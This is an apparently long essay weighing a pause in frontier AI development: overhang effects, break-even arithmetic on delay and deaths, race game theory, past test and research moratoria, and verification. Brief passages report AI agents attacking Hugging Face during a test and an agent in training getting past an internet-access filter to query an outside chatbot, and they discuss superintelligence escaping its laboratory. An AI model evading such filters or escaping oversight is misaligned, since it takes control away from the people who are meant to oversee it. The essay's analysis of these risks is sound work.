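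The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a more recent reason to worry. Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* explains that Anthropic had a contract to supply Claude for classified work, on condition that nobody used it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop those conditions, the Pentagon named the company a supply chain risk rather than simply cancelling the contract. It usually keeps that label for firms that a foreign government effectively controls. A government that could also decide which models a company may train would have an even stronger threat.

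Large companies might gain power too. According to The Week, *National Review* warned in an editorial that regulation could "entrench" Anthropic and OpenAI "as virtual utilities". In Newcomer's *13 Videos from CVAI*, Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, calls the concentration of AI in a few laboratories the industry's biggest risk. He thinks many moderately capable models would be safer because no single company could do outsized harm. His new company sells models that businesses can own, so he has an interest in this too.

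Advocates of a pause can reply that it would restrict the leading companies most, because they train the biggest models. That depends on the threshold. If lawmakers set it at today's frontier, the leaders would have to stop and others could catch up. But the Sanders–Casar threshold is far below today's frontier, so during the pause, companies that already had stronger models on sale could keep selling them, and no newcomer could train a competing model.

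Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that if everyone relies on a few models, one weakness can do damage everywhere, as happened in the 2000s when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows. They would rather make society better at coping with harm. For instance, governments could help hospitals and schools find security flaws in their computer systems, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures would work against human attackers too.

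Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restrictions is that rivals and free models catch up with the frontier within months, so keeping a model from others achieves little. But a pause would stop the frontier from moving, so once the others had caught up, they would have nothing stronger to copy. A pause would also provide time to prepare hospitals and schools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and they want governments to be ready to change course if AI turns out differently than they expect. They published their second essay in May 2026, before the summer's incidents.

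*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their comparison with earlier technologies but also opposes slowing down. It argues that because AI is so unusual, America and its allies must not slow their defences while adversaries improve their attacks. This is a good reason to exempt defensive tools from a pause, but a weaker reason to train stronger general models, since the same model may be just as useful to an attacker who steals it.

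### The jump when a pause ends

Belrose argues that most pauses would stop companies from training stronger models but not engineers from designing better chips. An overhang is the stock of unused chips and methods that would build up in the meantime. If a government then lifted the pause all at once, companies could use years of improvements in a single training run. People would have little time to notice what was wrong with the resulting model, and the older AI systems they trusted might be too weak to help them check it.

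If the computing power available for the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, roughly as it did in the early 2020s, then after a two-year halt a company could train a model with 25 times (5 × 5) as much computing power as the last one. That is a big step, though smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which estimates suggest was more than 60-fold.

A 25-fold jump assumes that companies keep expanding during a pause as fast as they did before it. The computing power used in a training run depends on how much the company spends and how much computing each dollar buys. If computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending has to grow about 3.8-fold a year to make up the rest. Investors fund that growth because they expect it to produce a better model to sell, and they would be much less willing to do so if nobody could train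 one.

| Budget for the largest run during a two-year halt | Possible jump in computing power |
|---|---|
| Grows 3.8-fold a year, as before | 25 times |
| Grows by half each year | About 4 times |
| Stays the same | About 1.7 times |

So 25 times is an upper limit on the growth in computing power, and the true figure could be far lower. It probably wouldn't fall to 1.7, because companies would still buy chips to run their existing models and could switch those chips to training when the pause ended. Better methods would also add to the jump. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments during its delay, and UA.News reports that Amodei expects them to make up for part of the lost time. But a six-week delay creates little overhang, since even fivefold growth a year would allow a jump of only about 20% in that time.

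A data-centre moratorium would reduce the overhang further, because companies wouldn't buy chips they had nowhere to install. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to impose one. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, thinks a moratorium would crash the AI market, and that advocates of a pause are mistaken about the politics even if they are right about the risks.

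Without a pause, companies would have reached the same 25-fold increase by the same date, so an overhang doesn't make AI more powerful than it would otherwise have been. With a pause, people lose the chance to study the models in between, but they get two years to study the existing models and prepare for stronger ones. If researchers use those years badly, the pause could easily leave everyone worse off.

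Governments could also lift the limit in stages. Suppose that after two years they let companies increase the size of their largest runs fivefold every six months. Each step would be no bigger than a year's growth used to be, but the steps would come twice as fast, and companies would take another two years to reach where they would have been without the pause. Belrose objects that even a gradual end to a pause would make progress faster than normal, which is true if the limit rises quickly enough for companies to catch up. If governments raised it only fivefold a year, progress would never be faster than before, and AI would stay two years behind.

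The slowest schedule would be the hardest to keep. Companies might own enough chips to train a model 25 times bigger than the law allowed, and they would all ask for exceptions. Belrose expects most pauses to end hastily because of political pressure and competition from countries that hadn't paused. Lawmakers could make this less likely by writing the schedule into the original law, before any company had a stockpile of idle chips.

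## What a delay costs and what it saves

Andreessen says that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and Amodei says that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Both could be right. If so, whether to delay depends on how much safer AI would have to become in a year to outweigh the deaths caused by waiting. We can estimate this roughly with a few lines of arithmetic if we count only people who are already alive.

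### The break-even for people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. Call this yearly death rate *m*. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if somebody launched it today. Suppose it would otherwise cure ageing and disease, so everyone still alive would live enormously longer.

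If people launch now, each of them has a 1 − *p* chance of the long life. If they wait a year, each first has to survive the year, which has a chance of 1 − *m*. The risk they then face is *p* − *d*, where *d* is the amount by which the year of delay has lowered it. Waiting is better when

(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > 1 − *p*

and because *m* is small, that is almost the same as

*d* > *m*(1 − *p*).

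With a risk of 20%, the right-hand side is 0.75% × 0.8, or 0.6 percentage points. So a year's delay is worth it if it brings the risk below 19.4%.

The same calculation can be done in lives. Of the 62 million people who would die during the year of delay, superintelligence would have saved an expected 50 million, given the one-in-five chance that it would have killed them anyway. Lowering that risk by one percentage point saves an expected 83 million of the world's 8.3 billion people, so the delay must lower it by about 0.6 points to make up for the 50 million deaths.

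When the risk is 20%, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points, which is only 3% of the total. Once the risk is down to 2%, a year's delay has to remove more than a third of it to break even, which is a lot to achieve in that time. People who cared only about their own survival would therefore launch well before the risk reached zero.

All this assumes an almost unlimited gain. Suppose instead that success adds *G* years to each life, and that people have *R* ordinary years left, about 40 on average. Waiting now has another benefit, because if AI is going to kill everyone, they at least get one more ordinary year first. The condition becomes roughly

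*d* > (*m*(1 − *p*)*G* − *p*) / (*R* + *G*).

The first term in the numerator is the years lost by people who die while waiting, and the second is the extra year everyone gets if AI turns out to be fatal. The denominator is what each person would lose in a catastrophe.

| Years that success would add | Yearly fall in a 20% risk that justifies waiting |
|---|---|
| Practically unlimited | 0.60 points |
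| 1,360 | 0.57 points |
| 100 | 0.29 points |
| 50 | 0.11 points |
| 20 | None |

If AI would add less than about 33 years to people's lives, delaying it another year would do more good than harm, even if safety research achieved nothing. Most people alive today aren't about to die, so they could still gain those years after the delay. The case for hurrying therefore depends on AI defeating ageing, since a cure for cancer alone wouldn't add enough years.

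The young and the old also have conflicting interests, which the average obscures. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a year, so if the gain is unlimited, she should wait a year for any fall in the risk above 0.06 percentage points. An 85-year-old, whose chance of dying is nearer 10%, would need a fall of 8 points. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick or poor should usually prefer an earlier launch, and says their preference counts for more if society gives priority to the worst off.

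### People who do not exist yet

Those sums don't include people who haven't been born. The same philosopher included them in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). He argued that an advanced civilisation could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay means that some of those lives are never lived. Despite this loss, he concluded that a utilitarian who counts everyone should maximise safety instead of speed.

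Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with each year about equally valuable. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of that value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of it. On these assumptions, a one-point cut is worth a delay of ten million years. For people now alive, if the risk is 20%, the same cut is worth a delay of about 20 months.

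Neither calculation needs a different view of how dangerous AI is. The reversal comes from a moral assumption about whether it is a loss when people who could have existed never do. If it isn't, extinction costs 8.3 billion people the rest of their lives, and a long delay costs most of them nearly as much. If it is, extinction also costs all the lives that would have followed, and a delay costs very few of those. (Whether machine successors would count among them is part of the dispute over succession.)

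Ten million years is much too high, though, because humanity could die out in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk from AI against the other risks that accumulate while people wait. The break-even formula still works for someone who counts future people, but *m* becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI ends humanity. Nobody knows that figure. If it were 0.1%, cutting a 20% AI risk by one percentage point would justify about 12 years of delay.

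That delay is still seven times as long as people now alive should accept for the same cut in risk, but it is no longer practically endless. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and warned that any such estimate is very speculative.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because people can avoid that danger by not playing.

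He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the risk that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

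Nobody has to choose between now and never, so he next lets the risk fall by a fixed proportion each year and works out the best launch date. These are some of his results:

| How fast the risk falls | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% a year | Now | Now | Now | 14 years |
| 10% a year | Now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
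| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls very fast, researchers need only a short wait, and if it hardly falls, people die during a wait that does little to reduce the risk.

The shortest waits in this table depend heavily on the assumed death rate. To get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, Bostrom has to assume that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the true share. This is reasonable for a delay that lasts most of a lifetime, but it greatly exaggerates deaths in the next few years, because most people alive now are still fairly young. With 0.75% in the same equations, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about eleven years. The right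 answer is a little under eleven years, because people grow older as they wait.

He then discounts future years by 3% a year, supposes that life after AI would be twice as good, and allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. (Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.) These refinements make correcting the death rate matter less, because much of the loss from waiting then comes from postponing a better life. With the refinements and his own death rate, the best wait in the 20% example is 1.1 years, after which people would launch with a 17.9% chance that everyone dies.

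Bostrom's advice about when to pause comes from a more elaborate model. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it is built, researchers can examine the real system before its full release, which he expects to bring a "safety windfall". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI is built, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, then by 25% over the next year, and then by 5% a year again.

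An initial risk of 20% would fall to 15.5% by the time AGI arrived and to 8% sixteen months later. Five more years of work would only bring it to about 6%. The best pause in this scenario is about nine months, or sixteen months if the risk started at 50%. If people could also choose when AGI arrived, they would do best to build it immediately and then pause for sixteen months.

By this reasoning, the pauses that Sanders and Hendrycks want would come too early, unless Hodak is right that today's models already count as AGI. But Bostrom assumes the windfall instead of deriving it from evidence. He also assumes that a finished system does no harm until somebody launches it, yet the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. If a superintelligence could escape from the laboratory studying it, the most useful months for research would also be among the most dangerous, and rushing to reach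 them would be a mistake.

In another version, nobody knows how risky the finished system is, so researchers test it as they work, and a riskier system is more likely to fail a test. In the same five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results let people launch sooner. Bostrom concludes that a rule for responding to evidence is better than a fixed date, if whoever is in charge will obey it.

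He also lists ways a badly planned pause could do harm. One that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, and an exemption for national security could push AI research into the military. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban. He says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### What his critics say

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, mostly criticized Bostrom's decision to leave out future people. One argued that if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, politicians would surely call it a catastrophe, yet Bostrom's calculation would show no loss. The same reader added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality.

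Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this view, but thinks it deserves some weight alongside other views. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in thousands of years. That is true, but caring less about future people is different from not caring about them at all.

A little concern for future generations makes a large difference to how long people would wait. Another reader rebuilt the basic model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the 20% example, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%, and they could still expect 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120.

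The reader who did these sums also noticed that Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for centuries. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that he had meant only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk was acceptable. But the misunderstanding is understandable, because he headed his table "Acceptable AI-risk".

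The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom makes a more basic complaint in *Full speed ahead!*, that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, though he doesn't insist on unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He also thinks Bostrom has misjudged what people want. If you asked an ordinary person what chance of an AI apocalypse she would accept for a thousand-year life, he writes, she would probably think you were crazy. Haggstrom is 58, so by Bostrom's reckoning he should be more impatient for AI than most people.

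A person deciding how to vote can use the sums to work out what would maximise her own expected years, but this objection means that a company can't use them to justify making the choice for her.

Several readers also said that superintelligence isn't the only way to live longer. Bostrom considers this and finds that it would be reasonable to wait much longer if other medicine cut the death rate first. He suggests that if ageing were about to slow by 90%, a 50-year delay might lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would now. So every disease that scientists cure with narrow tools like AlphaFold means fewer people would die during a pause. But he treats such breakthroughs only as separate scenarios and never estimates how likely they are.

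Some readers feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. Bostrom's models count a catastrophe only as the loss of all remaining years of life. For anyone who takes this fear seriously, the acceptable risk is lower than his tables suggest.

### Growth against extinction

Bostrom compares years of life gained with years lost, while the economist Charles Jones starts with money. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his simplest model, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone in any given year.

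Suppose AI makes people 10% richer each year, with a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as that multiple is below 10, the growth rate divided by the risk. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less relative to staying alive, so the multiple rises. Eventually it reaches 10, and a planner acting on their behalf switches the AI off.

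How soon the planner stops depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer (the curvature of utility). If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being (log utility), the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People end up 55 times as rich if they survive, but there is a one-in-three chance that they don't. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of about 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the limit would be 5 instead of 10, and the planner would never start.

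Two people can agree about the growth and the danger and still disagree about whether to run the AI for four years or forty. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* reports that Jones was surprised by what he found. The model also implies that poor people should accept more risk for growth than rich people, because extra money improves their lives more.

The result changes if AI saves lives as well as making people richer. Someone may care very little about becoming 50 times richer and still want to live twice as long. When Jones lets AI reduce mortality, the planner in the model accepts much more risk, even if the value of extra wealth falls steeply as people get richer, because lives are then at stake whether AI is developed or delayed. A person who expects AI mainly to make the world richer should therefore be far more cautious than one who expects it to cure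 ageing.

Jones's basic model doesn't allow for the danger falling while people wait. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper, Houlden (2024) considers what happens if it does. In August 2025 Houlden found a mistake in the code behind his table of pauses. After the correction, a pause was best in more cases than the table had first shown.

Society might also be able to reduce the risk from AI by spending more on safety research, without a delay. Slides for a talk by Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, list a newer paper on how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk. If hiring more safety researchers would lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points in a year, people now alive could get that benefit without the 62 million deaths from a delay. A delay therefore has to be judged by how much safety it adds beyond what spending alone could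 achieve.

### Waiting in order to learn

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, make a case for gradual adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes every industry that adopts it more productive, but it may be dangerous, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to go back. People learn more about the danger over time, so it is best to start slowly in a few industries and speed up if no disaster happens.

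Acemoglu and Lensman's "Regulating Transformative Technologies" finds that a more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly if its possible damage grows along with its productivity gains, because there is more to lose by discovering the danger too late. It also finds that firms left to themselves adopt the technology too fast, since other people bear part of the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to learn by using AI in unimportant jobs first, but they are much more reluctant to let governments hold it back. Both approaches share a weakness, because gradual adoption reveals a danger only if some of it appears while adoption is still low. A hospital can try a diagnostic program on one ward, but there may be no small and harmless way to try a superintelligence.

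The classic argument for waiting comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), they considered whether to develop wild land, for example by flooding a valley behind a dam. A planner who waits can still build the dam next year, but can't get the valley back after flooding it. If people will soon know more about what the valley is worth, waiting has a value of its own, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

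For people now alive, the argument for delaying superintelligence to learn whether it is safe is weaker than it seems. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system would kill everyone, and a year of testing would reveal for certain whether it would. If people launch it now, each can expect 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120, more years of life. If they wait, there is an 80% chance that the system proves safe and they launch it a year later, after 0.75% of them have died. There is a 20% chance that it proves deadly, in which case they shelve it and live out their ordinary 40 years. Their expected lifespan is again about 1,120 years.

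So even a perfect test is worth only about a year's delay to them if nobody can repair a system that fails it. If engineers could repair it within the year, waiting would be worth about 270 extra years to each of them.

For someone who counts future generations, the test is worth far more, even if no repair follows, because shelving a deadly system saves everyone who comes later. Arrow and Fisher's argument also depends on one choice being harder to reverse than the other. Launching is clearly harder to reverse for humanity as a whole, but waiting is just as irreversible for the 62 million people who would die during the year.

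### Which numbers anyone has measured

The death rate is the only important number in these models that anyone knows well. The 1,400-year life expectancy starts from statistics about young adults, but there is no data showing that AI could give everyone a 20-year-old's chance of survival, or how many people would get the treatment. Bostrom takes his figure for how much people dislike gambling with their lives from studies in health economics, but nobody in those studies was choosing between 40 years of life and 1,400. The models also depend on how much future people matter, which nobody can measure.

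Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are matters of opinion, because there are no past cases of a civilisation building superintelligence from which to calculate a rate. In Grace's survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and individual answers varied widely.

People know least about how fast the risk falls per year of delay. Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99% a year because he has no measurement. Even a record of falling risk wouldn't show how much a delay helps, because researchers also make progress while companies build at full speed. The relevant figure is how much more progress they would make with a delay than without one. It could be negative if a pause moved the work to less careful builders or ended in a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

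The UK's AI Security Institute could repeat its tests for unsanctioned actions after a year of alignment work, which would give some evidence of how much the work had reduced the risk. But if models misbehaved half as often, the risk of extinction wouldn't necessarily have halved, because a superintelligence might fail in ways that today's models can't.

Even people who care only about those now alive would benefit from a year's delay if it removed more than 3% of the risk. If Amodei is right that a year or two of work could greatly reduce the danger, a delay would easily meet that threshold. Cutting the risk from 20% to 15% in one year, for example, would remove a quarter of it, about eight times what is needed. If alignment is so hard that a year's work removes only 1% of the risk, the same people would do better to launch. They would need to know which case they are in, but even the tests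 that Bostrom imagines can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

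## Whether a pause would hold among rivals

The break-even calculations treat humanity as one planner who can decide to wait. In practice, several companies and at least two governments would all have to wait, and each would worry that the others hadn't. A government could therefore decide to go fast even if it agreed that everyone would be better off going slowly.

### A race with two players

Suppose two countries each choose between slowing down and racing. If both slow down, each gets 3 points. A country that races alone gets 4, unless a catastrophe follows, which has probability *p*. If both race, each gets 2, with the same risk. A country that slows down alone gets 0, and a catastrophe leaves everyone with 0. On average, a country can expect these scores:

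| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4(1 − *p*) | 2(1 − *p*) |

If the rival races, racing is better at any risk short of certain catastrophe. If the rival slows down, racing is better only when 4(1 − *p*) is more than 3, which means *p* is below 25%. Below 25%, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best to race whatever the other does, so both race and get at most 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down.

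Above 25%, a country that expects its rival to slow down does best to slow down too, so mutual restraint is stable. But a mutual race is also stable, because no country wants to slow down alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

Whether a pause would hold among rivals depends on how dangerous their leaders believe AI is. Two governments that put the risk at 10% will race even if the true risk is 60%. If only one of them puts the risk that low, it will still race, and the other will see this and join in.

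The 25% figure also assumes that losing the race is no better than a catastrophe. If a catastrophe scores −10 and losing the race still scores 0, the threshold falls to about 7%. That is close to the median answers in Grace's survey, so a government that feared extinction much more than losing to its rival might already be in the trust dilemma.

Even then, a country has to be fairly sure that its rival is holding back. Let *q* be the chance that the rival slows down. With the original scores, slowing down is better when *q* is more than 2(1 − *p*) / (1 + 2*p*). That threshold is 88% if the risk of catastrophe is 30%, 50% if the risk is 50%, and about 15% if the risk is 80%. So leaders who think AI is less dangerous need better inspections to be sure enough that their rival has slowed down.

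### More teams and more information

Real competitors also decide how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

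A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that value exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

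Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Here are the chances of disaster that their formulas give when μ is 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

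Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows it is weak will skip precautions because it can't win any other way. When every team knows all the teams' abilities, the leader also drops its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. Extra teams usually add to the danger. But if ability matters much more than skipping precautions, and each team knows only its own ability, extra teams make the race safer because a weak team is less likely to come first.

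AI companies are probably nearest the bottom row, because public scoreboards rank their models. Inspections would give rivals still more information, but they could also support an agreement to pause. The teams in the model can't make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues accept that coordination could get them out of the trap. Inspectors who report only that a rival has stopped training build trust, but they might restart the race if they also report how good the rival's models are.

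### The argument that a race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs used to justify a race for superintelligence give a stronger reason not to race. Supporters of a race believe that superintelligence would let the first country to build it overpower all the others, even those with nuclear weapons. They also believe that governments understand this and care above all about surviving.

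If that is true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before anyone finished the work. America could avoid this only if China didn't understand what was at stake, if America could keep an enormous project secret, or if China thought it could win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

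America could also lose control of what it built. A system strong enough to defeat the Chinese army could presumably defeat the American one. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise other countries could keep up, but such fast growth would also make it hardest to control. If America kept control, whoever ran the project would have the means to stage a coup, so a race meant to protect democracy from China might end democracy in America.

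They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraint alone 0. A country with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They infer that verification could be far from perfect. This follows from the payoffs, but it depends on the assumption that even the winner of a race would do far worse than under mutual restraint.

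They give an example in which racing is still rational. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of superintelligence if it built it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build superintelligence. An agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision, so here too the decision depends on whether America can trust China to keep its word.

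The reply that seems hardest to answer comes from people who want a moratorium. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, set out to show in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that pausing can be in a country's own interest. In their model, a country that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both countries think the catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. But they found two situations in which a pause fails.

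When two countries are nearly level, both may race because each fears the other will get ahead, even though they know racing will probably end badly. When one is well ahead, it may want to pause, but the other can see a pause as a chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a moratorium seem limited at present, but they think this is changing because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. They cite open letters and opinion polls. Public opinion may well influence Congress, but we can learn very little about Xi Jinping's beliefs from a poll of Americans.

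They also found that a pause is easier to keep when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible, because a country that doubts it can win has less reason to gamble. Rapid progress therefore gives countries more reason both to pause and to gamble, because it makes the danger and the prize look more real.

A second problem with the argument against racing is that *The Manhattan Trap*, which Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024, is about a government project like the one that built the atomic bomb. They thought inspectors could distinguish such a project from civilian AI. In 2026, however, the organisations closest to superintelligence are companies that train products for paying customers. A president who accepted the paper's whole argument could refuse to start a government project and still preside over a race.

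### Two pauses that governments tried

The closest precedent for a pause between rival powers is the moratorium on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain stopped at the end of October, and the Soviets set off two more bombs in early November. After that, none of the three tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years, although they had no treaty and no inspectors.

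The moratorium on nuclear tests was weakening before it ended. France, which had not joined it, tested its first bomb in February 1960. President Eisenhower had already said that America was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed, and in about two months it set off more than 50 bombs, including the largest ever. Tests on that scale take months to prepare, so the Soviets must have been preparing while they were still negotiating. America resumed two weeks after they did. In 1962 President Kennedy said that the country would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium".

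In August 1963, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which each country could detect from outside the others' borders. The treaty didn't cover underground tests because the three countries couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow for tremors that might have been either tests or earthquakes. None of them tested in the atmosphere again, but they exploded hundreds of bombs underground. France and China didn't sign the treaty and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

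The treaty lasted because it covered only what everyone could see. That limit also meant that it reduced fallout far more than it slowed the arms race.

In October 2014, after a summer of accidents with anthrax and flu at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. In these experiments, biologists alter a virus in ways that may make it deadlier or more contagious, to learn what might cause a pandemic. The White House asked scientists already doing this work to stop voluntarily, and officials later exempted some projects. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and required an extra review for the riskiest proposals.

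That pause lasted three years because one government paid for most of the work it wanted to stop. A biologist who lost a grant couldn't easily find another, and no rival power stood to gain an advantage over America by making flu more contagious. The pause didn't bind private funders or laboratories abroad, and the argument continued after the review that followed. President Trump ordered another halt in May 2025. No government has similar power over frontier AI, because investors and customers pay for it. Control over the supply of chips may be the nearest equivalent.

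### What the companies did when pausing would cost them

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

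Anthropic had promised to slow down even if no one else did, and now promises to slow down only when it can do so without falling behind. The new promise probably describes more accurately what any company would do. But it is weakest in a close race, which is when the model of Armstrong and his colleagues predicts that the leader will be most careless. Anthropic's delay of its next flagship fits the new rule, because its AI model ranked first at the time.

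OpenAI stopped parts of its work more than once in 2026. On 18 August it said it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Soon afterwards Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the October release of its next model because of safety tests.

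OpenAI did all this without any promise from its rivals, which kept releasing models. So slowing down alone for a few weeks doesn't always score 0. But a company that falls slightly behind can catch up, while a country that lost a race for superintelligence might never get another chance. OpenAI was also reacting to its own agents' misbehaviour, so its pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would pause for a year if its models seemed well behaved.

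### What inspectors would have to check

Katzke and Futerman think verification is technically promising but political will is scarcer. Frontier training needs huge data centres, which satellites can photograph. They would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips, so that one method might catch what another missed.

An agreement would have to account for the chips, the buildings that hold them and what the chips are doing.

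| | What outsiders can check now | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The sales of the few companies that make advanced ones | Smuggled chips, and chips that a company rents in another country |
| Data centres | The size of large sites, and roughly how much power they can draw | Whether the computers are training a model or answering customers |
| Training runs | Whatever a company discloses or lets evaluators see | Runs that it hides, or splits between several sites |

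The last row matters most for a pause, and outsiders know least about it. Even an invited evaluator can struggle, as METR did at Anthropic. No agreement lets the United States and China inspect each other's data centres. Katzke and Futerman warn that their optimism depends on training staying big and concentrated. If engineers learned to split a training run among many small sites, or to get the same results with far less computing power, satellites would be of little use.

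The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because the inspections that would prove compliance also expose military secrets. Inspections of AI would expose commercial secrets as well. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that train frontier models away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training site without learning about the military one.

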